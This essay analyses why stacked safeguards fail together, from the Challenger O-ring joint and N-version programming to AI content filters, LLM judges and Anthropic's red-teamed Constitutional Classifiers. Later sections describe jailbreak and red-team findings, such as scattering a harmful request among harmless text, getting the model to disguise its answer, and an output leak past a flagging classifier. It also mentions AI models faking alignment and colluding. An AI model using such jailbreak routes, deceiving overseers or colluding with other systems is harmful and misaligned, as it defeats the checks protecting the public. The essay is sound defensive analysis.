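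A company that hasn't yet built its safeguards also has to decide how many to build. In *Assembly of Systems Having Maximum Reliability*, Derman, Lieberman and Ross (1972) consider a manufacturer who can set each component's probability of working, as long as the probabilities add up to a fixed total. The manufacturer should make the probabilities equal if the components are in series, but put the whole total into one component if they are in parallel. With a total of 0.9, for instance, two parallel components at 0.45 would work about 70 percent of the time, while one at 0.9 would work 90 percent of the time.

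That apparent argument against having several safeguards assumes that the last improvements cost no more than the first. *Optimal Allocation of Resources in Systems* (Derman, Lieberman and Ross, 1974) gives a more general rule for parallel components. It is best to spend the same amount on each component if each extra dollar removes a smaller fraction of the remaining failures than the one before, and again to put all the money into one if each extra dollar removes a larger fraction. Spreading the money is probably right for many filters, since obvious attacks are usually easier to catch than unusual ones.

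### Pairing good safeguards with poor ones

Under Kremer's formula, good workers belong together. For two safeguards in parallel with independent failures, the probability that at least one works is

*Q* = *q*₁ + *q*₂ − *q*₁*q*₂

The gain from improving the first safeguard is ∂*Q*/∂*q*₁ = 1 − *q*₂, which shrinks as the second safeguard gets better. Differentiating again gives

∂²*Q*/∂*q*₁∂*q*₂ = −1

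The cross derivative is now negative, so a good safeguard is worth most when paired with a poor one. The matching result therefore reverses, as it does for Kremer's backup pilots.

Suppose a developer has two products of equal size and risk, and each needs two safeguards. The four available safeguards have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If the developer sorts them, putting the two good ones on one product and the two poor ones on the other, the products score 0.99 and 0.75, for a total of 1.74. If the developer mixes them, giving each product one of each, both score 0.95, for a total of 1.90. With two safeguards of quality *a* and two of quality *b*, mixing raises the total by (*a* − *b*)², the same amount by which it lowers the total when qualities are multiplied, as in Kremer's model.

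Reliability theorists had found both results by the early 1970s. Derman and colleagues report that a manufacturer who wants as many working series systems as possible should put the best components together, then the next best, and so on. For parallel systems, the manufacturer should make their reliabilities as equal as possible. An exactly equal arrangement is optimal if one exists. If none does, Derman and colleagues offer a method that swaps components between systems to make their reliabilities more equal, though it may not find the best arrangement.

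Their goal was to maximize the number of working systems, so every failure counted equally. A developer may care much more about misses in one product, such as an assistant for chemists, than in another, such as a film recommender. In the example, putting both good safeguards on the dangerous product lowers its misses from 5 percent to 1 percent but raises the other product's misses from 5 percent to 25 percent. If the two products receive equal numbers of harmful requests, the change is worthwhile if a miss in the dangerous product is more than five times as harmful as a miss in the other.

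## How did the Challenger's backup seal fail to be a backup?

In the accident that gave Kremer's formula its name, two seals were supposed to work in parallel, and hot gas got past both.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Popular accounts blame the accident on one cheap part among thousands. Collins (2013), in *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development*, writes that "one minor part, an O-ring" failed in the cold while the other components were in order. The Hindu's *What is O-ring theory in Economics?* attributes the accident to "a simple gasket".

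In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Each such joint had two O-rings, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed.

### Two seals of the same kind

A booster's case consisted of steel segments stacked end to end. A tongue on the lower rim of one segment fitted into a groove on the upper rim of the segment below. Two O-rings, rubber loops about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the case and filled the gap between the tongue and the inner wall of the groove. At ignition, pressure from the motor was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it. If gas got past the first ring, it would push the second into place in the same way.

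Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, based the joint on the one in the Titan III, a reliable Air Force rocket with one O-ring per joint. The NASA officials who chose Thiokol's bid in 1973 praised the second ring for making the joint more reliable. But making room for that ring required a longer tongue, which contributed to the joint bending more under pressure than the Titan's, and this bending later disabled the backup.

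Thiokol's first design paired a bore seal, which presses against the cylindrical wall of the joint, with a face seal, which presses against a flat surface. Thiokol preferred this pair to two bore seals because the two types depended on different manufacturing tolerances for their fit and responded differently during assembly. A machining error that spoiled one seal would be less likely to spoil the other.

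With NASA's agreement, Thiokol later switched to two bore seals. The face seal would have needed tapered pins to keep it squeezed, and according to an analysis, the pins would pop out at ignition. Two bore seals also made it easier to assemble the motor on its side for tests. We can't tell whether the original pair would have saved the Challenger, because movement of the tongue might have disturbed a face seal too. But the change removed a deliberate difference between the seal and its backup.

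### The joint opens under pressure

In September 1977, Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its engineers expected the pressure to push the tongue and the inner wall of the groove together. Instead the two bent apart, by up to 0.052 inches (1.3 mm) at the first ring. The joint was stiffer than the case on either side of it, so the case walls levered the joint open as they bulged outward, an effect engineers called joint rotation.

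Both rings leaked in this test, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters. A Marshall engineer thought joint rotation had loosened both rings. Thiokol blamed repeated squeezing, because it had raised and released the pressure 20 times and the rings had leaked only in the last few cycles. If Thiokol was right, the leak did not show that the rings would fail in a single firing.

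Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wanted Thiokol to redesign the joint. In January 1979, after further tests, he wrote a memo, which his superior signed, warning that the second ring could "become completely disengaged from its sealing surface". In 1980, a NASA review committee recommended bursting a case with one of the O-rings removed, which would have helped show what a single ring could do. NASA replied that its existing and planned tests were enough.

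### From 1R to 1

NASA classified the shuttle's components by what would happen if they failed. Criticality 1 meant a component's failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. Criticality 1R, with R for redundant, meant the component had a backup, and both would have to fail to cause such a loss.

In November 1980, NASA issued a document that classified the joint as 1R but also said that no one could verify the backup once the pressure in the motor passed about 40 percent of its expected maximum. At that point the joint opened far enough for the second ring to lose its compression, and NASA did not know whether the ring would seal again if the first one failed. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager at the time of the accident, told the commission that he would have classified a joint with that description as 1.

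High-pressure tests in May 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray was right, and in December they changed the classification to 1. The new entry described a leak past the first ring as a "single-failure point" that could lead to the loss of the shuttle and its crew. It cited the Titan's record with one ring and tests of the shuttle's first ring as reasons to fly anyway. The shuttle's rules required systems like this one to survive a failure, so NASA waived that requirement in March 1983.

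In practice, most of the people responsible kept relying on the second ring. Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, told the commission that the joint lacked a backup only if its parts fit together badly and the first ring failed after the joint had opened. Many of the forms for tracking problems still listed the joint as 1R, and the commission found that one tracking system did so on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident.

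The commission concluded that the wrong label had prevented key managers from making informed decisions. *The Challenger Accident* argues that the commission put too much weight on poor communication, and that the engineers and managers sincerely believed the joint was safe. If so, correcting the forms might have changed little, because people had kept believing in the backup even after the official change to Criticality 1.

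Some flights seemed to support that belief. In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, engineers found heat damage on the second ring of one of these joints for the first time. They took this as evidence that the backup worked. In April, the first ring in a different joint, at the rocket's nozzle, never sealed, and the second ring held even though gas eroded 0.032 inches of it. But the case was more rigid at the nozzle joint, which NASA still classified as 1R. Roger Boisjoly, a seal expert at Thiokol, warned his managers that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the second ring held.

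In August 1985, Thiokol told Marshall that whether the second ring would seal depended on when the first one failed. The second ring was a dependable backup only if the first failed within 170 milliseconds of ignition. It was less likely to seal if the first failed between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and unlikely to between 330 and 600 milliseconds.

The evening before the Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F (12°C). Managers at Marshall challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers, partly on the grounds that the second ring would provide a backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, later said that they had been counting on the second ring to seal under the worst conditions.

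### What the cold did

When the joint opens, a squeezed O-ring has to spring back quickly to stay in contact with the metal. Thiokol tested this in 1985 by squeezing a ring between two plates and then moving the plates apart about as fast as the joint opens. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. A real joint finishes opening in about 0.6 seconds, so even on a mild day the seal relied on gas pressure to push the ring into place in time.

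The air was 36°F (2°C) when the Challenger launched, 15°F colder than at any earlier launch, and the commission estimated that the coldest part of the failed joint was at about 28°F (−2°C). It calculated that the gap could widen by as much as 0.029 inches at the first ring and 0.017 inches at the second, and concluded that the rings had probably not kept up with the widening gap. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly gives a larger figure, 0.042 inches, for the opening of the joint at full pressure.

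Earlier flights also suggested that cold affected the joints. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had heat damage or escaping gas at the O-rings between segments, compared with only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. According to the commission, the managers who discussed the launch had compared only the flights with damage, which concealed the pattern.

Besides the cold, the joint's narrow gap was a problem. Earlier flights had stretched the two segments, so the average gap between the tongue and the groove was only about 0.004 inches before ignition. That squeezed the rings so tightly that they filled their channels, leaving little room for gas to get behind them and push them into place. In small-scale tests, a joint with this gap sealed consistently only at 55°F or above, while one with a 0.020-inch gap usually sealed even at 25°F.

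Ice may also have disabled the second ring. About seven inches of rain had fallen on the shuttle while it stood on the launch pad, and tests after the accident showed that water in the joint could freeze and push the ring out of position. *Casing Joint Design*, a chapter of a 1986 House of Representatives committee report, says that either ice or the combination of joint rotation and stiff rubber unseated the second ring.

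### One cause for two failures

When a single condition makes several components fail together, engineers call it a common cause. Here, the joint opened and the cold rings could not expand fast enough to keep it sealed. Even a second ring made exactly to specification would have faced the same widening gap.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a common cause can matter. Suppose that on ordinary days each ring fails to seal in 1 launch out of 100, independently of the other, so both fail in 1 out of 10,000. Suppose also that in 1 launch out of 100 the joint opens in a way that defeats both rings. If *p* is each ring's failure rate on ordinary days and *c* is the probability of the common cause, the probability of a leak is

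*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*² = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1 in 100. An engineer who looked at each ring's record separately would find that it failed in about 2 percent of launches. Multiplying the two rates would then give a leak in 1 launch out of 2,500, which is about 25 times too optimistic. Making both rings ten times more reliable on ordinary days would barely change the true figure, while halving the probability of the common cause would nearly halve it.

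We can also write the change in the joint as a structure function. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 1 if the first and second rings are sound, and let *g* be 1 if the joint stays closed enough for the second ring to work. Then

φ = 1 − (1 − *x*₁) × (1 − *g* × *x*₂)

While *g* is 1, this is the formula for two components in parallel. Once the joint opens too far, *g* is 0 and the formula reduces to φ = *x*₁. The first ring is then a minimal cut set by itself, in series with everything else the shuttle needs to survive. A faulty second ring does no harm while the first one holds, so the two rings are not in series with each other. In the cold, the opening of the joint threatened the first ring too, so the joint had to resist opening, and neither ring could compensate if it didn't.

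The repair that engineers had planned before the accident fits this diagnosis. A steel lip on the tongue would hook over the inner wall of the groove and stop the joint from opening. Marshall ordered 72 case segments with this lip in July 1985, but in August it expected to need 27 months to put the change into use. The short-term measures included thicker O-rings.

The two rings also shared a weakness in the putty that shielded them from the burning fuel. One advantage of having a second ring was that workers could check for leaks before each launch by pumping gas into the space between the rings. This pushed the second ring into the right position but pushed the first to the wrong side of its channel. Because the putty could hide a leak in the first ring, engineers raised the test pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which gave hot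 gas a path to the rings and exposed the first ring to more damage. Problems with the O-rings between segments appeared on 14 percent of the seven flights tested at the lower pressure and 56 percent of the 15 tested at the higher one.

### Was the O-ring a weak link?

As the popular story says, the seal was critical and cold rubber contributed to the disaster. A ring that stayed springy below freezing might have prevented it. But the story omits the second ring, and its claim that the other components were in order is true only in the sense that they met their specifications. The commission found that all the flight hardware delivered to the launch site, including the O-rings, met its design specifications. It blamed "a faulty design unacceptably sensitive to a number of factors", among them temperature, the dimensions of the parts and the effects of reuse. Stricter inspection against the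 same specifications would not have found the fault.

Whether the Challenger illustrates Kremer's formula depends on what counts as a component, as it did for the waiter's job. If the whole joint is one component, the formula's name fits, because the joint's failure alone could destroy the shuttle. The House committee's chapter notes that although the second ring was redundant by design, "there was no backup for the joint". If each ring is a component, the formula does not describe the design, because the rings were supposed to back each other up. The formula also assumes that components fail independently, but the rings' failures were not independent.

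The necessity claim is also more plausible for the joint than for either ring. A useful minimum standard for the rings would have had to specify how quickly they must follow the metal as this joint opened, at the lowest temperature in which NASA was willing to launch. Nobody could have set that standard by studying the ring alone, and Mulloy noted on the eve of the launch that NASA had no launch limit for the joint's temperature.

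## Do stacked AI safeguards fail independently?

The Challenger's second seal gave little protection because the same conditions defeated both seals. AI safeguards could fail together in a similar way, since wording that gets a harmful request past the input filter may also get the reply past the output filter. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that whenever one fails they all do, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time.

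### The correlation formula

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the miss rates of two safeguards that examine the same harmful cases. Their joint miss rate is the share of those cases that both let through. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, 1 if the two safeguards miss exactly the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Then

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

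This follows from the definition of correlation. If each miss scores 1 and each catch scores 0, the average product of the two scores is the joint miss rate, and subtracting *p*₁*p*₂ gives their covariance. The standard deviation of each score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and the correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

For the laboratory supply company's two filters, which each miss 10 percent of harmful requests, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.09*r*. With no correlation, both filters miss 1 percent of harmful requests. A correlation of 0.2 nearly triples that to 2.8 percent, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5 percent. Even then, the second filter stops almost half of the harmful requests that the first lets through.

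Correlations are hard to compare between pairs of safeguards with different miss rates. Two safeguards can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone, so if one misses 10 percent and the other 40 percent, *r* can be at most about 0.41.

### Shared weaknesses in training methods

Dung and Mai ask which of seven methods for training or designing safe AI would fail under the same conditions. Two of the methods train a model to produce outputs that raters prefer, with people as the raters in one and AI systems in the other. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits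 hard tasks into easier ones for AI assistants, and their combined work is used to train the next model.

They then consider seven failure modes, meaning conditions that give a method a non-negligible chance of failing:

- The method costs so much that developers won't use it.
- AI capabilities advance too far or too suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
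- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave widely.
- Judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training generalizes in dangerous ways.

The two feedback methods and weak-to-strong generalization share five of these failure modes. These three are also the cheap methods, which fit easily into the way companies already train models. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate could expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, and representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses, but both depend on good behaviour generalizing safely. Of the seven methods, only Scientist AI avoids this dependence, but it is likely to reduce performance, which gives companies a reason not to adopt it.

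Dung and Mai reached these results by reasoning, not by measuring how often the methods fail. Some entries in their summary table are debatable even by their own account. For instance, the table lists neither deception nor collusion as a failure mode of iterated amplification, but they write in their discussion that AI systems working on separate subtasks may be prone to both. Two methods that share a failure mode may also fail in different cases, so the overlap does not give a value for *r*.

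They also argue that research should often favour a method with unusual weaknesses over a more dependable one that fails in the same conditions as the other methods. If so, a component's own score can be a poor guide to its value.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

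*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random tests. Twenty-three versions were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

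Copying probably doesn't explain the shared faults, because all the ones Knight and Leveson first analysed involved programs from both universities. Some programmers had simply made the same mistake, such as forgetting one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from a single application, and did not conclude that N-version programming never works.

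Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how such overlap can arise without any contact between programmers. Let θ(*x*) be the difficulty of an input *x*, measured as the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

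P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var is the variance. The first term is the joint failure rate under independence. The second measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another, so failures are independent overall only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to filters. Say a fifth of harmful requests are hard to recognize, and each of two filters independently misses a random half of those but catches all the easy ones. Each filter then misses 10 percent of all harmful requests. A quarter of the hard requests get past both filters, which is 5 percent of the total instead of the 1 percent obtained by multiplying the two miss rates. The correlation between the filters' misses is 0.44, although neither filter's mistakes affect the other's.

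Littlewood and Miller later extended this theory to programs developed by different methods. In their model, the covariance between the difficulties the two methods encounter replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. If one filter can miss requests only in one fifth of the traffic, and the other only in a different fifth, they never miss the same request. This is the theoretical case for combining safeguards that work in different ways.

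*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Twenty-three models wrote programs in three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed an initial test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, whereas about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

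### Rules and judges

Yang measured how safeguards for AI agents overlap, using 1,119 proposed actions labeled with how a safeguard should respond. The correct response to 560 of them was to block the action. Besides the short blocklist described earlier, Yang tested a larger rule layer, which compares each action with 174 text patterns, and four language models acting as judges. Three of the judges were Anthropic's Claude models, and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nobody adapted the actions to evade the safeguards, so the results don't show how the safeguards would perform against an attacker who looks for gaps.

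| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

One judge missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions. The rule layer caught 52 of those 59, or 88 percent, which is about its success rate on all harmful actions. The second judge caught only 30 of them, or 51 percent, although it caught 89 percent of harmful actions overall. With these figures, the correlation formula gives an *r* close to zero for the rule layer and the first judge, and about 0.43 for the two judges.

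Yang also expresses the overlap as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is how many independent safeguards of typical quality would produce the measured joint miss rate. If *g* is the geometric mean of the safeguards' miss rates, which for two safeguards is √(*p*₁*p*₂), then

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Two judges that each miss 10.5 percent and jointly miss 5.2 percent have an *n* of about 1.3, so the second judge adds roughly a third of what an independent one would. The rule layer and a judge have an *n* of about 2.1, close to the 2 that independence would give. Chance pushed the figure slightly above 2.

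The measure works best when the miss rates are similar. If a blocklist misses 85.7 percent of harmful actions and a judge misses 10.5 percent, the pair scores about 1.87 even if the blocklist catches nothing that the judge misses. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score for each pair as well as the measured one.

Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang later added a judge from DeepSeek, and its pairs with the other judges scored about the same as pairs of Claude models. Model family made somewhat more difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-generated labels for products in online shops, which reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

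Researchers have also estimated how many independent votes a panel of judges is worth. With *n* judges and an average error correlation of *r*, the estimate is

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its 21 judges, but their average correlation of 0.36 made them equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.8, because it approaches 1 divided by the average correlation as the panel grows.

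### When a safeguard refers a case to a person

The safeguards in Yang's test could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. For the percentages in the table above, a harmful action sent for review counts as caught. Yang also reports stricter figures, in which only blocked harmful actions count as caught.

The choice of count matters most for GPT-5.5, which sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. It was the most accurate judge on the lenient count, missing 1.4 percent of the harmful actions, but ordinary on the strict count, where it missed 9.8 percent. When Yang added it to the three Claude judges, it caught 21 more harmful actions on the lenient count, blocking 13 and sending the other eight to a person.

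The right count depends on what the human reviewer does. At the laboratory supply company, the lenient count would be fair if the employee refused every harmful order that a safeguard sent for review, and the strict count would be fair if the employee approved them all or nobody had time to look. Yang had no human reviewers to measure. The choice of count reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time because the lenient count favoured the judge that referred the most cases.

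The rule layer and a judge fail more independently than two judges do, regardless of this choice. On the strict count, any two of the original judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four together were equivalent to 1.65. The rule layer and any one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

### Does a safeguard's own score predict what it adds?

When a second safeguard joins a first, the joint miss rate falls from *p*₁ to

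*p*₁ × (1 − the share of the first safeguard's misses that the second catches)

We don't use the second safeguard's own miss rate here. It would equal the share we need if the safeguards failed independently, but Yang's judges show how wrong that assumption can be.

As with the blocklist, Yang added other safeguards to the four groups of three judges and counted the extra harmful actions each safeguard caught. The table gives totals over the four groups, so the same action can count more than once.

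| Added safeguard | Harmful actions missed alone (strict) | Extra actions caught (strict) | Extra actions caught (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rule layer with upgrade | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 | 21 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

The rule layer and the fourth judge had nearly the same miss rate, but on the strict count the rule layer caught about four times as many additional actions. Even the blocklist caught a few additional actions.

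The upgrade, a set of extra rules for cloud computing, reduced the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. On the collection of actions where it helped most, all four judges had already caught every harmful action that the new rules caught. If the laboratory supply company required its rule layer to miss no more than 12 percent of harmful actions, an upgrade like this would turn a fail into a pass without making the system safer. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related risk in redundant software, where debugging can make each program more reliable but may also make the programs' remaining faults more alike.

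Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found similar differences in defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Two filters that were similarly weak on their own contributed quite different amounts when added to another filter. An input filter that looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability reduced attack success by an average of 19 percent on its own, and removed about a third of the remaining attack success when added to another input filter. An output filter reduced attack success by 16 percent on its own, but removed only about a tenth of what remained when added to another output filter.

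In Luo and Han's tests, the best single defence reduced attack success by 80 percent, and a combination of six reduced it by 97 percent. But Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well against unprotected models, so the attacks were not designed to defeat these combinations.

A safeguard's own score is still informative. The full rule layer missed far fewer harmful actions than the blocklist and also added far more protection to the stack. But when a safeguard backs up others, it makes more sense to set a minimum for how many of their misses it catches.

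That figure would also need regular checking, because a provider can change the model behind a judge. On Yang's lenient count, one version of Claude Sonnet missed 95 harmful actions as a judge, while an older version, with a different collection procedure, missed 21. The overlap between judges, and the lack of detectable overlap between judges and rules, hardly changed.

### Did Yang show that rules and judges are independent?

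Yang found no detectable correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judges' misses, but did not establish independence. Before collecting new answers from the judges, Yang decided to count a pair as independent only if a miss by the judge neither doubled nor halved the odds of a miss by the rule layer. None of the four pairs met this standard after correction for multiple tests. Joint misses were so rare that the estimates were imprecise. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with a miss by one cutting the odds of a miss by the other to a third, or raising them tenfold.

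Much of the 1,119-action test also came from collections that the rule layer's developers had used to improve the rules. They had tuned the rules on one of the three collections and added missing rules after seeing cases in another. The rule layer missed about 6 percent of the harmful actions in each of those two. In the third collection, which covers cloud systems and other areas that the rules did not target, it missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 52.9 percent. Even if its misses there were independent of a judge's misses, it would stop only about half of the harmful actions that the judge let through.

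Yang then tried 558 samples of risky code from another research team. The rule layer missed 431, and each of the three Claude judges missed between 336 and 407. On these samples, the overlap between the rules and each judge was about midway between none and complete. The favourable result in the main test may therefore depend on the rules already covering most of the dangers in that test.

It is also unclear why the judges miss the same actions. They may share a way of reading actions that leads them to the same mistakes, or some actions may be hard for any judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32 to 62 percent of the excess joint misses, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts referrals. The measure of difficulty is imperfect, so the rest may not come from a shared way of reading actions.

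### Three meanings of "fail together"

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that "these safeguards fail together" can mean three things:

- An attacker who tailors a separate prompt to each safeguard succeeds at the same harmful tasks against both.
- The same prompt gets past both safeguards. The correlation formula describes this case.
- An attacker defeats the whole assembled system.

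They measured all three with seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat, two small open models from 2023. Two of the safeguards were filters that look for statistically odd text. One was a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Two were probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. The last two were an added instruction that encourages refusals and a method that runs the model on several altered copies of a prompt and returns a response from the majority. The attacks were automated, and the main one adapted to each safeguard.

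Alotaibi and Ahmed began with the tailored prompts. On Vicuna, the pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Much of this correlation arose because some harmful tasks were easier to get out of the model than others. When they ran the same attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguards, the successes in different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for task difficulty reduced the average correlation between the safeguards from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71 percent. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the drop was only 34 percent.

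How a developer should respond to overlapping misses depends on their cause, although the cause does not change the joint miss rate. If two filters share a blind spot, replacing one with a different kind of filter may help. If the model complies too readily on certain tasks, replacing a filter may not help, and training the model to refuse those tasks would be a more direct fix.

For the second meaning, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts on Vicuna. One text filter and one probe blocked none of them, so the outcomes with either safeguard in place were identical and their correlation was 1. Both safeguards were inactive at the settings used, but this correlation could be mistaken for the worst possible shared weakness. To avoid this mistake, Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the same prompts through the unprotected model for comparison.

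Attacks on the combined system succeeded more often than would be expected from testing each safeguard separately. With six safeguards on Vicuna and no guard model, the expected success rate was 47 percent, but the measured rate was 57 percent. The best of the six alone let 65 percent of attacks through, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as expected.

The guard model alone stopped nearly as many attacks as the full set of seven safeguards. It let 3 percent succeed, and adding the other six lowered that to 2.3 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But its performance depended heavily on the kind of attack. A second kind of automated attack succeeded against it 19 percent of the time, despite trying far fewer prompts. If the minimum safety level allowed at most 5 percent of attacks to succeed, the guard model would have met it on the first attack but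 not the second.

The other six safeguards did affect ordinary users, because they made Vicuna refuse many more harmless prompts. It refused 26 of 100 with the guard model alone and 83 with all seven safeguards. Those 83 included 23 that it had answered when Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard separately.

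## How does a deployed safeguard system depend on each of its parts?

Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled their seven safeguards for an experiment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built safeguards called Constitutional Classifiers for commercial use and has published results for them. It has rearranged these safeguards three times since 2025 and paid people to attack each version, so we can see what happened as the components changed.

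### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It is meant to stop people without expert training from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field.

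A single leaked answer is less dangerous, because making such a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Kremer's multiplication here lowers the attacker's chances, because the attacker needs every step to succeed. A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because a method that works for one step probably works for the others too.

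The first version of the system placed two classifiers around the model. Both were language models that Anthropic had trained on artificial examples, generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content (the "constitution"). For example, the constitution permitted explaining high-school chemistry but forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals. The input classifier read the prompt. The output classifier read the answer as the model wrote it and updated its score after every token (a word or part of a word), so the system could stop an answer midway. The model's own training to refuse was a third safeguard.

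### What the first red-teamers found

Through HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for finding security flaws, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. A language model graded each answer against those of a model without safety training. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the unrestricted model's average.

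The participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which succeeded on all ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. An improved version, focused on chemical weapons, refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95 percent of a set of automated attacks, while the model without classifiers blocked 14 percent. Anthropic has since said that bug bounty participants found one universal jailbreak against this first generation of classifiers.

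Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the red-teamers' prompts with different components in place:

| Components in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
| Model with safety training | 14% |
| Trained model and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained model and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training stopped only about an eighth of the attacks that worked on the unrestricted model, yet the whole system stopped nearly all of them. So the system did not need the model itself to be good at refusing these prompts. The figures probably understate what each component can do, because the red-teamers wrote their prompts to get past all three. Many red-teamers also changed the meaning of the questions in the process, which is probably why even the unrestricted model answered successfully only 16 percent of the time.

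One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error, not the classifiers. Users kept receiving up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The code that stops an answer is in series with the output classifier, because flagging an answer does not help if nothing stops it. Anyone who set minimums only for the model and the two classifiers would have overlooked this code. Anthropic's researchers had the same problem again while developing later versions, and concluded that bugs in the surrounding software can defeat even a perfect classifier.

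### Harm that two separate filters miss

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks on the two-classifier design. Some scattered a harmful request among harmless-looking pieces of a longer text, and others got the model to disguise its answer.
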